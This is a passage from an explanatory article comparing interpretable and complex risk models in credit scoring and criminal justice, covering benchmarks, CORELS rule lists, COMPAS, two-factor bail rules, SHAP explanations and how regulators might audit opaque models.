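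Older evidence from credit files is mixed on whether interpretable models are less accurate. In 2015, Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight retail credit datasets. According to the summary in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 AUC points. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on FICO's data, and that an additive model Rudin had worked on won one of the prizes. A result from one dataset can show that interpretable models aren't always less accurate, but it can't show that they rarely are.

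Rudin argues that interpretable models can also improve accuracy by helping people find errors in the data. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved the predictions far more by correcting data errors that they found by reading the models. Benchmarks can't measure this advantage because they give every method the same finished data.

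### Measured losses

Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans, with up to about 300,000 borrowers in each. Two pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, performed best. Their developers trained them on large numbers of artificial tables. A bank gives such a model data on its past borrowers and new applicants together, and the model predicts the applicants' outcomes without further training. The bank never obtains a formula fitted to its own data, as it would by fitting a scorecard.

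| Method | Mean AUC on 14 datasets | Lead over logistic regression (AUC points) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 5.0 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 4.5 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 | 3.5 |
| Random forest | 0.739 | 2.4 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.725 | 1.1 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | – |

TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets, so its lead doesn't come from a few unusual portfolios. However, the five-point gain depends on which opaque model a bank chooses. XGBoost, a very common choice, was only about one point ahead of logistic regression and trailed CatBoost by more than that.

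The table may also be unfair to scorecards. Baesens and colleagues gave logistic regression standardised values, without the binning that lets a scorecard capture nonlinear relationships. But binning doesn't always make logistic regression as accurate as more complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* used weights of evidence on a well-known set of credit card accounts from Taiwan, and logistic regression still reached only 0.719 against 0.775 for XGBoost. The Taiwanese files record six months of payment delays, bills and payments. Chi and Birbil's five-line scorecard came from a dataset with ten summary characteristics, on which their simple method practically tied with XGBoost. The gap was probably larger on the Taiwanese data because monthly histories contain more combinations for a complex model to exploit.

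Besides ranking borrowers, a credit model has to predict how many of them will default, so that the bank can set prices and reserves. Of the four models that Baesens and colleagues checked, logistic regression predicted the overall default rate best, with an average error of 0.08 percentage points. TabPFN-3 underestimated defaults in every dataset, by 1.4 points on average, and CatBoost overestimated them by 1.3. Banks can correct such errors by recalibrating the model, so these results are a reason to be careful with complex models but not to reject them.

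Monotone constraints reduce accuracy much less than switching to logistic regression does. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares boosted trees with and without the constraints, using three software libraries and five public datasets. The losses below are averages across the libraries. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so an increase means worse predictions.

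| Dataset | Borrowers used for training | Characteristics constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

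The largest loss was 2.9%, for one library on the Polish data. These percentages slightly understate the losses because they are relative to the whole AUC, and guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. On the Taiwanese credit card data, a fall of 1.1% from an AUC of about 0.775 is 0.9 points. That is far less than the 5.6-point gap between logistic regression and XGBoost on the same accounts, although the two studies prepared the data differently.

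Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce accuracy in large portfolios and reduce it most in smaller ones with many constraints. Five datasets aren't enough to separate the effect of portfolio size from that of the number of constraints, since the two largest also have the fewest characteristics. The German result is too imprecise to help because it comes from only 300 test cases, and in one library the constraints even seemed to improve accuracy. The Polish data give the clearest warning that constraints can reduce accuracy. One plausible explanation is that some financial ratios signal high risk at both extremes, so a rule that lets risk move in only one direction as the ratio rises forces the model to be wrong at one end.

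A lender that wants a fully readable model must also choose among several kinds. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets from many fields. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and a simple method called naive Bayes did poorly, but the others had no stable ranking. The researchers couldn't predict from a dataset's size, balance or other properties which method would do best. They included no opaque models, so their results don't measure how much accuracy a lender loses by choosing a readable one, but they suggest that a lender should try several readable models before concluding that none is good enough.

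The choice matters more when the model predicts an amount. On the other 137 datasets, where the outcome was a number, explainable boosting machines ranked first and plain linear models ranked near the bottom. Baesens and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted what share of a defaulted loan the bank would lose. Linear regression explained 34% of the variation, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%. A bank could therefore keep a scorecard for loan decisions and still have good reason to use a more complex model to estimate its losses.

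### What an AUC point is worth

*The Financing of Debt Relief* (2026) derives a formula that turns AUC into money for companies with limited cash that must choose which cases to fund. The average gain per candidate from ranking them, compared with choosing at random, is

R × p × (1 − p) × (AUC − ½)

where p is the share of candidates who would succeed and R is what a success pays. The formula assumes that every candidate is worth funding if there is enough cash, and it averages over every possible budget, from nothing to enough for everyone.

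A lender can use the same arithmetic. If 100,000 people apply and 10% of them would default, one extra AUC point replaces about 90 defaulters with 90 people who repay (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 100,000). If each replacement is worth $5,000, the AUC point is worth $450,000. At that rate, TabPFN-3's five-point lead over logistic regression would be worth over $2 million, while a monotone constraint that lowers an AUC of 0.78 by 0.2% would cost about $70,000. If only 1% of applicants would default, an AUC point prevents only about ten bad loans, though each may be much larger if the loans are mortgages.

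*Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) gives an older, higher estimate of about $500,000 a month in extra profit from a 5% increase in the Gini statistic, with 3.5% more applicants accepted. If the 5% means five percentage points, that is roughly $200,000 a month for each AUC point, since Gini equals 2 × AUC − 1. The estimate comes from one lending process, and the amount depends on the volume of loans.

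No conversion of this kind is exact, because a lender works at one cutoff and the AUC covers the whole list of applicants. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives an example with ten applicants, five of whom would repay. One model has an AUC of 0.80 and the other 0.72. Suppose the lender can make only three loans. The lower-AUC model's top three applicants all repay, while one of the other model's top three defaults. The higher-AUC model's advantage comes from how it ranks people near the bottom of the list, whom the lender would refuse anyway. A bank should therefore compare models at the approval rate it uses before choosing one for its higher AUC.

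### Where simplicity is cheap

A scorecard loses the least accuracy when a few summary characteristics contain most of the information, as in the data behind the five-line scorecard. For a large consumer portfolio with more detailed files, monotone boosted trees are usually the better compromise, because they keep most of the accuracy and rule out the least defensible decisions.

Simple models also perform fairly well when defaults are rare. Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters from six large datasets until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted. Logistic regression had trailed CatBoost by more than five AUC points when 15% defaulted, but at 0.25% it was slightly ahead, with an AUC of 0.689 against 0.683. TabPFN-3, a pretrained model, still led with 0.718. Results were similar for small portfolios. With 750 borrowers, CatBoost was only 0.4 points better than logistic regression, and TabPFN-3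 was 2.7 points better. A small lender therefore loses little accuracy by choosing a scorecard over boosted trees, but the choice is harder than it was a few years ago because pretrained models have a larger advantage.

Simpler models lose considerable accuracy when lenders have detailed monthly histories or must predict the size of a loss. Even monotone constraints may reduce accuracy for corporate lenders that use dozens of financial ratios. More data doesn't necessarily make up for a simpler method. When FinRegLab added bank account records to ordinary credit files, machine learning on the combined data was the most accurate. Machine learning on the credit files alone generally came second, ahead of logistic regression on both sources.

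People with short credit histories are hard to score because they have few of the characteristics that a scorecard relies on. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* tests a compromise, a logistic scorecard with a boosted correction, and measures how much of each prediction comes from the scorecard. The hybrid matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, but the scorecard supplied at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of borrowers.

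The same method gained 1.5 AUC points over logistic regression on survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The share of people for whom the correction made up more than 30% of the prediction differed by 18 percentage points between rural and urban respondents, and by 32 points between those with at most primary schooling and those with more. The survey recorded who had a bank account, not who repaid a loan, so it is only indirect evidence about lending. Still, a lender that adopts a partly readable model should check for which groups its decisions remain readable.

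The drop in accuracy varies so much between portfolios that a bank can't estimate its own from somebody else's benchmark. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. To do this, a lender would fit a binned scorecard, an additive model and monotone boosted trees to its own records, and compare their losses at its own cutoff. The extra work is small compared with the $450,000 that one AUC point was worth in the example above.

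## Simple and complex risk scores in criminal justice

Courts and parole boards use risk scores similar to credit scores, but an error can keep someone in jail. In lending, the best complex models beat logistic regression by up to five AUC points, but in several criminal justice comparisons, simple and complex models performed almost equally well on the same defendants.

A pretrial score helps a judge decide, soon after an arrest, whether to release a defendant until trial. It estimates the chance that the person will miss a court date or face a new charge. A parole score helps a parole board decide whether to release a prisoner early. Most scores rely heavily on age and criminal history, and some add a long questionnaire. The judge or board usually keeps the authority to decide, but Louisiana's board has lost much of it. ProPublica reported in 2025 that a new state law bars thousands of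 prisoners from early release based on a score called TIGER, which takes no account of their efforts to rehabilitate themselves.

### COMPAS and the cost of secrecy

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is one of the most widely used American risk scores. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its core version uses the answers to 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Separate models score the risk of violent reoffending and the risk of reoffending in general, each from 1 to 10. COMPAS labels scores of 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. Its owner, Equivant, does not publish the full formula.

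This secrecy hurt Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York. According to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, the parole board denied him parole because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He then found an error in one of the score's inputs. The faulty score was still in his file when he went back to the board, and he couldn't show how much the error mattered because the company keeps the weights secret. With a published points table, he could have corrected the input and recalculated his score in front of the board.

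If Equivant had published a complicated model, Rodríguez could also have rerun it, though he would have needed a computer and perhaps an expert. But publication doesn't prevent mistakes. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) notes that officials have miscalculated even the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published checklist of nine factors, in serious criminal cases. A questionnaire with over 130 items offers many more chances for error, and nobody can verify some of the answers.

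### Finding the best short rule list

Angelino and colleagues wanted to know whether a transparent model could match COMPAS. An ordinary search might miss the best one, so they built an algorithm, CORELS, that can prove it has found it. CORELS produces rule lists, which are chains of if–then statements. The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

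R = share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than half a percent of the predictions. For recidivism, the algorithm had about 122 ready-made conditions to choose from, such as "aged 18–20 and male". There are about 25 billion ways to choose and order five of them.

CORELS avoids checking most of these by building lists one rule at a time. For each partial list, it adds the mistakes already made to the penalty for the number of rules. Later rules apply only to people whom the earlier rules didn't cover, so they can't undo those mistakes. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of people, giving R = 0.350. A partial list with two rules that have already misclassified 33.5% has a total of 0.345. Adding another rule raises the total by at least 0.005, so no extension can get below 0.350,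 and CORELS discards every longer list that begins with those two rules.

Other bounds narrow the search further. A rule that applies to fewer than 0.5% of people can't reduce errors enough to offset its penalty. Two partial lists with the same rules in a different order cover the same people, so CORELS extends only the more accurate one. It also counts mistakes that no list could avoid. For example, if ten defendants have identical records and four of them reoffend, any list must be wrong about at least four. With this last bound, CORELS finished in about a minute, after evaluating some 28 million partial lists, whereas the search without it ran out of memory after more than two hours.

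Once the search has ruled out every remaining possibility, the best list found has a certificate of optimality, meaning that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower R on the same data. The certificate covers only the data used to build the list, so the researchers still had to test the list on other people.

They used records on 6,907 people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, had assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. A typical optimal list reads:

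1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

For a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, the first rule doesn't apply but the second does, so the list predicts a new charge. On her 23rd birthday the prediction changes to no new charge, although nothing else about her has changed. The list also predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A court that objects to treating men and women differently can leave out sex. Using only age and prior offences, CORELS found a list of two rules that was again about as accurate as COMPAS.

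Running the algorithm on ten overlapping portions of the data produced seven lists like the one above and three with another rule, which predicts a new charge for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would therefore get opposite predictions from lists that are each optimal for their own portion. These lists are a small example of a Rashomon set.

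### How the scores compare

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, also used the Broward records. They asked 400 people recruited online to each read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predict who would reoffend. They then trained a logistic regression on the seven characteristics in those descriptions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports the regression's accuracy.

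| Study | Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | CORELS rule list (age, sex, prior offences) | 66.5% |
| | COMPAS | 66.0% |
| Dressel and Farid | Logistic regression with seven characteristics | 66.6% |
| | COMPAS | 65.4% |
| | Online volunteers | 62% |

About 46% of the people in the CORELS study faced a new charge within two years, so predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. The rule list was half a percentage point more accurate than COMPAS, but that difference is too small to matter because accuracy varied by nearly two points between portions of the data. Random forests and seven other methods did not do statistically significantly better. Dressel and Farid found that even a regression using only age and prior convictions nearly matched COMPAS.

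The volunteers' result is weaker evidence for leaving prediction to people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and again found that people did about as well as the algorithms, but the algorithms did better than people on three other datasets.

These comparisons all use one county's records, and they may make the simple models look better than they are. The researchers fitted those models to Broward County, whereas many states use COMPAS with only minor adjustments. They also reduced COMPAS's ten-point score to a yes or no, which throws away information. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems. It uses data from Broward County and Kentucky, and predicts the probability of six categories of crime, each over six months and over two years. No black box did significantly better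 on any of these twelve problems than the interpretable models, some of which fit on one page.

The interpretable models also generally outperformed COMPAS and the PSA, but some of that advantage probably comes from local training, since models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other. Comparing simple and complex models fitted to the same local data is a fairer test of simplicity, and those models performed equally well. Rudin co-wrote both this study and the CORELS paper, but Dressel and Farid reached a similar result independently.

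More recent work does not suggest that established tools have become much more accurate. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) objects that research of this kind reduces a case to a single outcome and hides how decisions accumulate across hearings. If complex models have an advantage in criminal justice, it could plausibly come from using sequences of hearings, much as monthly payment histories helped them in lending.

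### Why accuracy is so limited

Even a model that measured everybody's risk perfectly would make many mistakes. Suppose half of all defendants have a 30% chance of a new charge and the other half have a 62% chance, so that 46% face one overall, as in Broward County. The most accurate model would predict "no" for the first half and "yes" for the second. It would be correct for 70% of the first half and 62% of the second, or 66% overall, and its AUC would also be 0.66. This invented example shows that a model with two-thirds accuracy isn't necessarily badly built. Better data could distinguish people's risks more sharply, as Angelino and colleagues expect, but a more complex formula can't recover information that the records don't contain.

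The records are also a poor measure of crime. The Broward studies count a new charge as reoffending, so someone who commits a crime without being caught counts as a success. If 60 of 100 released people commit a crime and prosecutors charge 46 of them, a perfect prediction of who offends will appear to be wrong about 14 people. Wang and colleagues count only charges that lead to a conviction, which excludes some false accusations but misses more actual crimes.

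A complex model may have higher measured accuracy without being better at predicting crime. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a model with detailed data on where people live can predict charges better by learning where the patrols go.

### The case for a complex model

The best-known argument for using more capable models in this field is based on a comparison between a complex model and judges. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained boosted decision trees on 758,027 pretrial cases from New York City. They estimated that following the model's recommendations could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law.

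Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. If cases are assigned to them more or less at random, their defendants are similar. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose behaviour they know, and use the model to choose ten more to detain. If the remaining 80 miss fewer court dates than the 80 the stricter judge released, the model's choices were better than that judge's.

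This comparison can't test a policy of releasing people whom even lenient judges detain. For the larger simulations, the researchers had to assume that detained defendants would behave like released ones with similar records. If judges detained some people because of warning signs that aren't in the records, the simulations overstate the gains.

Judges may also care about consequences that the model ignores, such as a defendant losing a job while in jail. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data to allow for this. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility. This supports the claim that many judges make avoidable mistakes, but it doesn't show that correcting them takes a complex model.

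### Bail rules with two factors

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, made the comparison that the New York figures leave out. They studied 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large urban prosecutor's office. On a third of them, they fitted a logistic regression with two characteristics, scaled the coefficients so that the largest was 10, and rounded them to whole numbers:

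| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

Under one version of the rule, the court releases anyone with 10 points or fewer and sets bail for the rest. A 35-year-old who has missed two court dates gets 10 points and goes home. A 24-year-old who has missed one gets 12 and has to pay bail.

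Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with 69% under the judges, while the share of all defendants who failed to appear would rise from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 characteristics did almost exactly as well as the two-factor table. These estimates also depend on guesses, made with a separate statistical model, about what defendants would have done under a different decision. The conclusions held up when the researchers allowed for information that only the judges had.

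Much of the gain seems to come from consistency. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants, while others released only half. Judges released young defendants with four or more missed court dates about as often as older ones with a single missed date. A short scoring table can correct these inconsistencies as well as a random forest can. The study covers nonviolent cases and missed court dates, so a complex model might still do better at predicting violence. The effect of either kind of score also depends on how judges respond to it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that most judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it.

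A checklist may lose less of a judge's nuance than one would expect. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simple decision trees with a few cues accurately reproduced British bail decisions. The paper also gives a good reason to keep some discretion: a judge may learn something important that isn't available as training data.

Courts that want a published checklist can use the PSA, as New Jersey, Kentucky and Houston have done, but it may not suit their defendants. In Kentucky, Wang and colleagues found that the PSA's score for new criminal activity was poorly calibrated at its higher values: the risk it implied didn't match how often people reoffended. A court with enough records could keep the short format and refit the points to its own data.

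### Whether simplicity creates inequity

*Algorithmic fairness* recounts ProPublica's 2016 finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk by COMPAS. The rule list from CORELS shows a similar disparity, although it uses only age, sex and prior offences. Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Replacing COMPAS with this readable list makes a likely source of the disparity visible but does not remove it.

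Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who both worked on the New York bail study, argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) that simplification can do further harm. They define a simple score as one that ignores some facts and gives everyone who matches on the rest their average score. They measure efficiency by how well the selected people turn out and equity by how many of them come from the disadvantaged group.

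Suppose 200 defendants have each missed one court date, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one. In both groups, people with a steady address return to court 90% of the time, and people without one return 60% of the time. In the advantaged group 70 people have a steady address, compared with 40 in the disadvantaged group. The court will release 100 people. A score that counts only missed court dates gives all 200 the same result, so the court has to choose at random.

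| How the court chooses 100 people | Released from the disadvantaged group | Expected to return to court |
|---|---|---|
| At random, because all scores are equal | 50 | 76.5 |
| By group, advantaged first | 0 | 81 |
| Disadvantaged people with a steady address first, then at random | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| By steady address | 36.4 | 90 |

Releasing disadvantaged people with a steady address first is better than the simple score on both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, every simple score that averages together people with different true values can be improved in this way. They also prove that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. Group membership adds no information when the court uses addresses, but it becomes informative when the court ignores them, because 81% of the advantaged group would return and only 72% of the disadvantaged group would.

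There is a parallel in hiring, where a field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after local laws barred employers from asking about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race.

However, a court that buys a more complex model won't necessarily get a fairer one. In the example, the most accurate rule releases people based on address alone, and it frees fewer disadvantaged people than random selection would. The rule that improves both measures must treat the two groups differently, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. The proof also relies on separating people by group as well as by their other characteristics. It assumes that true risk doesn't depend on group and that the decision-maker can measure it. If police charge one group more readily for the same conduct, a complex model can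 reproduce that difference in finer detail.

The theorem doesn't establish the size of the inequity either, which depends on how much the ignored facts would have improved the predictions. In the bail data of Jung and colleagues, 62 additional characteristics improved predictions by almost nothing, so a more complex score would have little to correct on average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover every form of simplicity and interpretability.

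A court can check for the problem directly. In the example, the simple score predicts a 76.5% return rate for both groups, which is too low for one and too high for the other. Wang and colleagues looked for such gaps in two interpretable models of two-year reoffending in Kentucky. The predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants and for men and women, but less consistently calibrated for people recorded as "Other". If a court finds a gap, it can look for a missing factor, such as a steady address, and add it to the table.

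## Allowing complex models under audit

A court can run the same calibration check on an opaque score as on a simple one. One alternative to requiring simplicity is therefore to permit the complex model and have somebody examine it.

Auditors often need more than a model's results. Results don't show why a bank refused an applicant, and a model that will fail in the next recession may look fine until then. Auditors therefore also use post-hoc explanations, which are simplified accounts of an opaque model's output, made after the model is built.

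### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP is one of the most widely used explanation methods. It takes the difference between the prediction for one person and a reference prediction, and divides it among that person's characteristics.

Suppose an opaque model gives a typical applicant, who has no late payments and uses little of her credit limit, a 5% risk of default. Another applicant has a late payment and uses most of her limit, and the model puts her at 35%. To divide the 30-point difference, the software also runs the model on mixtures of the two people:

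| Late payment | Heavy card use | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| Yes | No | 15% |
| No | Yes | 7% |
| Yes | Yes | 35% |

Adding the late payment first raises the risk by 10 points, while adding it after the heavy card use raises it by 28. SHAP reports the average, 19 points. Card use adds 2 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its average is 11, and the two contributions add up to 30.

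With more characteristics, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added. Twenty characteristics give about a million mixtures, so in practice the software tries a sample and estimates the rest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, show that this estimate has the same form as an older method called LIME. Both look for a simple linear model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

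Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, each x′ is an altered copy of the applicant's data, π sets how much each copy counts, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. LIME uses rules of thumb to set π and Ω, while SHAP uses game theory so that the contributions add up correctly.

Even an honest SHAP explanation can mislead the applicant. She may think "late payment: 19 points" means her risk would fall by 19 points without the late payment, but it would fall by 28. Without the heavy card use, it would fall by 20 points, not 11. A scorecard avoids this problem because its points are fixed.

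The answer also depends on choices the applicant never sees, such as the reference group and how the bank prepared its data. Changing the reference group can change which factor counts most against her. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that a routine decision, such as how to group ages, could make a characteristic look much less important while the explanation matched the model's outputs almost as well as before.

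### Why explanations can be wrong

Rudin objects to relying on explanations of complex models. An explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and the bank could use the explanation instead. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation alone which applicants those are.

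An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica approximated the secret score with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model using only those two could have produced the same pattern. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

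This argument shows that no explanation can stand in for the model in every respect, but an explanation may still help an auditor, who usually has a narrower question. A summary that is wrong about many individuals may still be right about whether the model penalises people for living in a certain area.

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem for an auditor. Slack and colleagues built models that decided on race or sex alone, yet for most people the standard LIME and SHAP explanations did not name race or sex as the most important factor. This is a good reason not to treat an explanation that looks fair as proof that the model is fair. But these models were extreme, and an auditor who compared their decisions by race or sex would have seen the discrimination at once. Explanations are therefore most dangerous when an auditor relies on them instead of checking the decisions.

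*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews several later ways of manipulating explanations. It argues that there is a limit to what any post-hoc method can guarantee, though audits that use explanations can still be useful in practice.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company's explanations are true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a random sample of people, the decisions about them and the explanations they received. Each explanation is a simple rule that is supposed to hold for everyone in a region around the applicant, meaning people similar to her. To test the rule, the auditor needs to find other people in that region and check whether the model treated them as the rule predicts.

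But these regions are often tiny. Suppose an explanation covers people who resemble the applicant on 20 unrelated characteristics, and half the population resembles her on each one. Only about one person in a million resembles her on all 20. An auditor with 300,000 decisions would probably find nobody to compare her with, and so couldn't tell whether the company had made the explanation up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows as the regions shrink. They conclude that customers who pool their explanations can't check them when the model uses many characteristics, and that a serious auditor needs access to the model or its training data. Their proof doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region, but customers can't verify SHAP explanations any more easily.

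### Regulating a description of the model

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) assume that a description of a complex model leaves things out, and ask when a regulator should still allow the model and regulate the description.

In one model, a lender builds a formula that predicts repayment and wants the smallest possible mean squared error. The regulator would prefer a somewhat different formula, perhaps because she worries more about recessions or about gaps between ethnic groups. She can't take in all of a complex formula, so she sees only a short description of it, a linear regression of its predictions on a few variables.

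The regulator has two options:

1. She can allow only simple models, meaning linear formulas with a few variables. She then understands everything and can dictate every coefficient, but the predictions are less accurate.
2. She can allow any model whose description has the coefficients she specifies. This is a delegation set, except that she defines it by what the description looks like.

Under the second option, the lender does best by following the regulator's instructions for the part of the model that the description covers and keeping its own preferred model for the rest. The regulator therefore has full control over the described part but none over the rest.

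Call the lender's ideal model f_L and the regulator's f_R. Let x be the variables in the description and z the variables in the simple model, with a and b as their coefficients. When the two parties want different predictions for the same borrowers, the second option is better for the regulator if and only if

minₐ E[(f_L − f_R − a·x)²] < min_b E[(f_R − b·z)²]

where E is the average over borrowers. On the left is the part of their disagreement that the description fails to capture. On the right is the part of the regulator's own ideal that a simple model fails to capture. She should allow complexity when the disagreement is easier to describe than the model she wants.

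Suppose half of all borrowers have a late payment and half use their cards heavily, independently of each other. The regulator's ideal model adds 20 percentage points of risk for a late payment and 10 for heavy card use. The lender would also add 20 points for a late payment but only 4 for heavy card use, because it cares less about the recession in which heavy users would default. The regulator can follow only one of these two variables.

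If she insists on a simple model, late payments are the better variable to use. The model then assigns everyone the same risk for card use, which is 5 points too high for light users and 5 too low for heavy users, so the mean squared error is 25. If she allows the complex model and controls how it treats late payments, the lender still gets card use wrong by 3 points per borrower, and the mean squared error falls to 9. If she controls how it treats card use instead, the disagreement disappears.

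| Points the lender adds for heavy card use (regulator wants 10) | Simple model | Complex model, description covers late payments | Complex model, description covers card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| −4 | 25 | 49 | 0 |

In the second row, the lender treats heavy card use as a good sign. The simple model now beats the complex one if the description covers late payments, but not if it covers card use. A general-purpose explanation would pick late payments, because they account for most of the variation in the predictions. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with a "targeted" description, built from the variables that best capture the disagreement.

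The theory's conclusion changes if the lender and regulator agree about every borrower's risk and differ only about which borrowers matter most. A flexible model then suits both, because it can be as accurate as possible for everyone if the lender has enough data on every kind of borrower. A simple model has to compromise between kinds of borrower, and the lender and regulator would want different compromises.

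### A test on credit card borrowers

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 518 variables to predict whether each person would repay over the next two years. They built the models on four-fifths of the files and tested them on the rest. The complex model was XGBoost, and the simple one was a linear regression on five variables. Each description also used five variables.

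In the first test, the regulator wanted a smaller gap between the average scores of minority and other borrowers. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses but did not give it to the scoring models. The best targeted description for this aim uses the variables that best reveal each borrower's group. It included the average credit card limit, for example, while the general description included the number of accounts that had ever been 60 days overdue.

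| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general description | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted description | about 0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, lender sets the coefficients | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator sets the coefficients | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

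The approval rates apply to a lender that accepts everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. With the targeted description, the complex model closed the approval gap and predicted repayment better than either simple model.

The simple model did better on fairness than the paper's introduction implies. According to the introduction, the model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but the detailed results show that the gap fell from 4.5 points to 1.0 when the regulator set the coefficients. The simple model also produced a slightly smaller gap in average predictions than the targeted description did, which is the gap the regulator in the theory cares about. The complex model's main advantage in this test was therefore its accuracy.

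But the constraint removed much of that accuracy. With the targeted description, the complex model's squared error was 0.1031, the same as that of a regression on a single commercial credit score. A lender would have built a 518-variable model that predicted about as well as a score it could have bought, though the study doesn't report how large a gap the commercial score would have left.

In the second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. The researchers had no recession data, so they assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. The regulator's best simple model had a recession error of 0.175, compared with 0.156 for the complex model with either description. Targeting made almost no difference here because the variables that predict default in general also predict default in a recession. It mattered more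 in the first test, where the best predictors of default were quite different from the best predictors of group membership.

### What the result depends on

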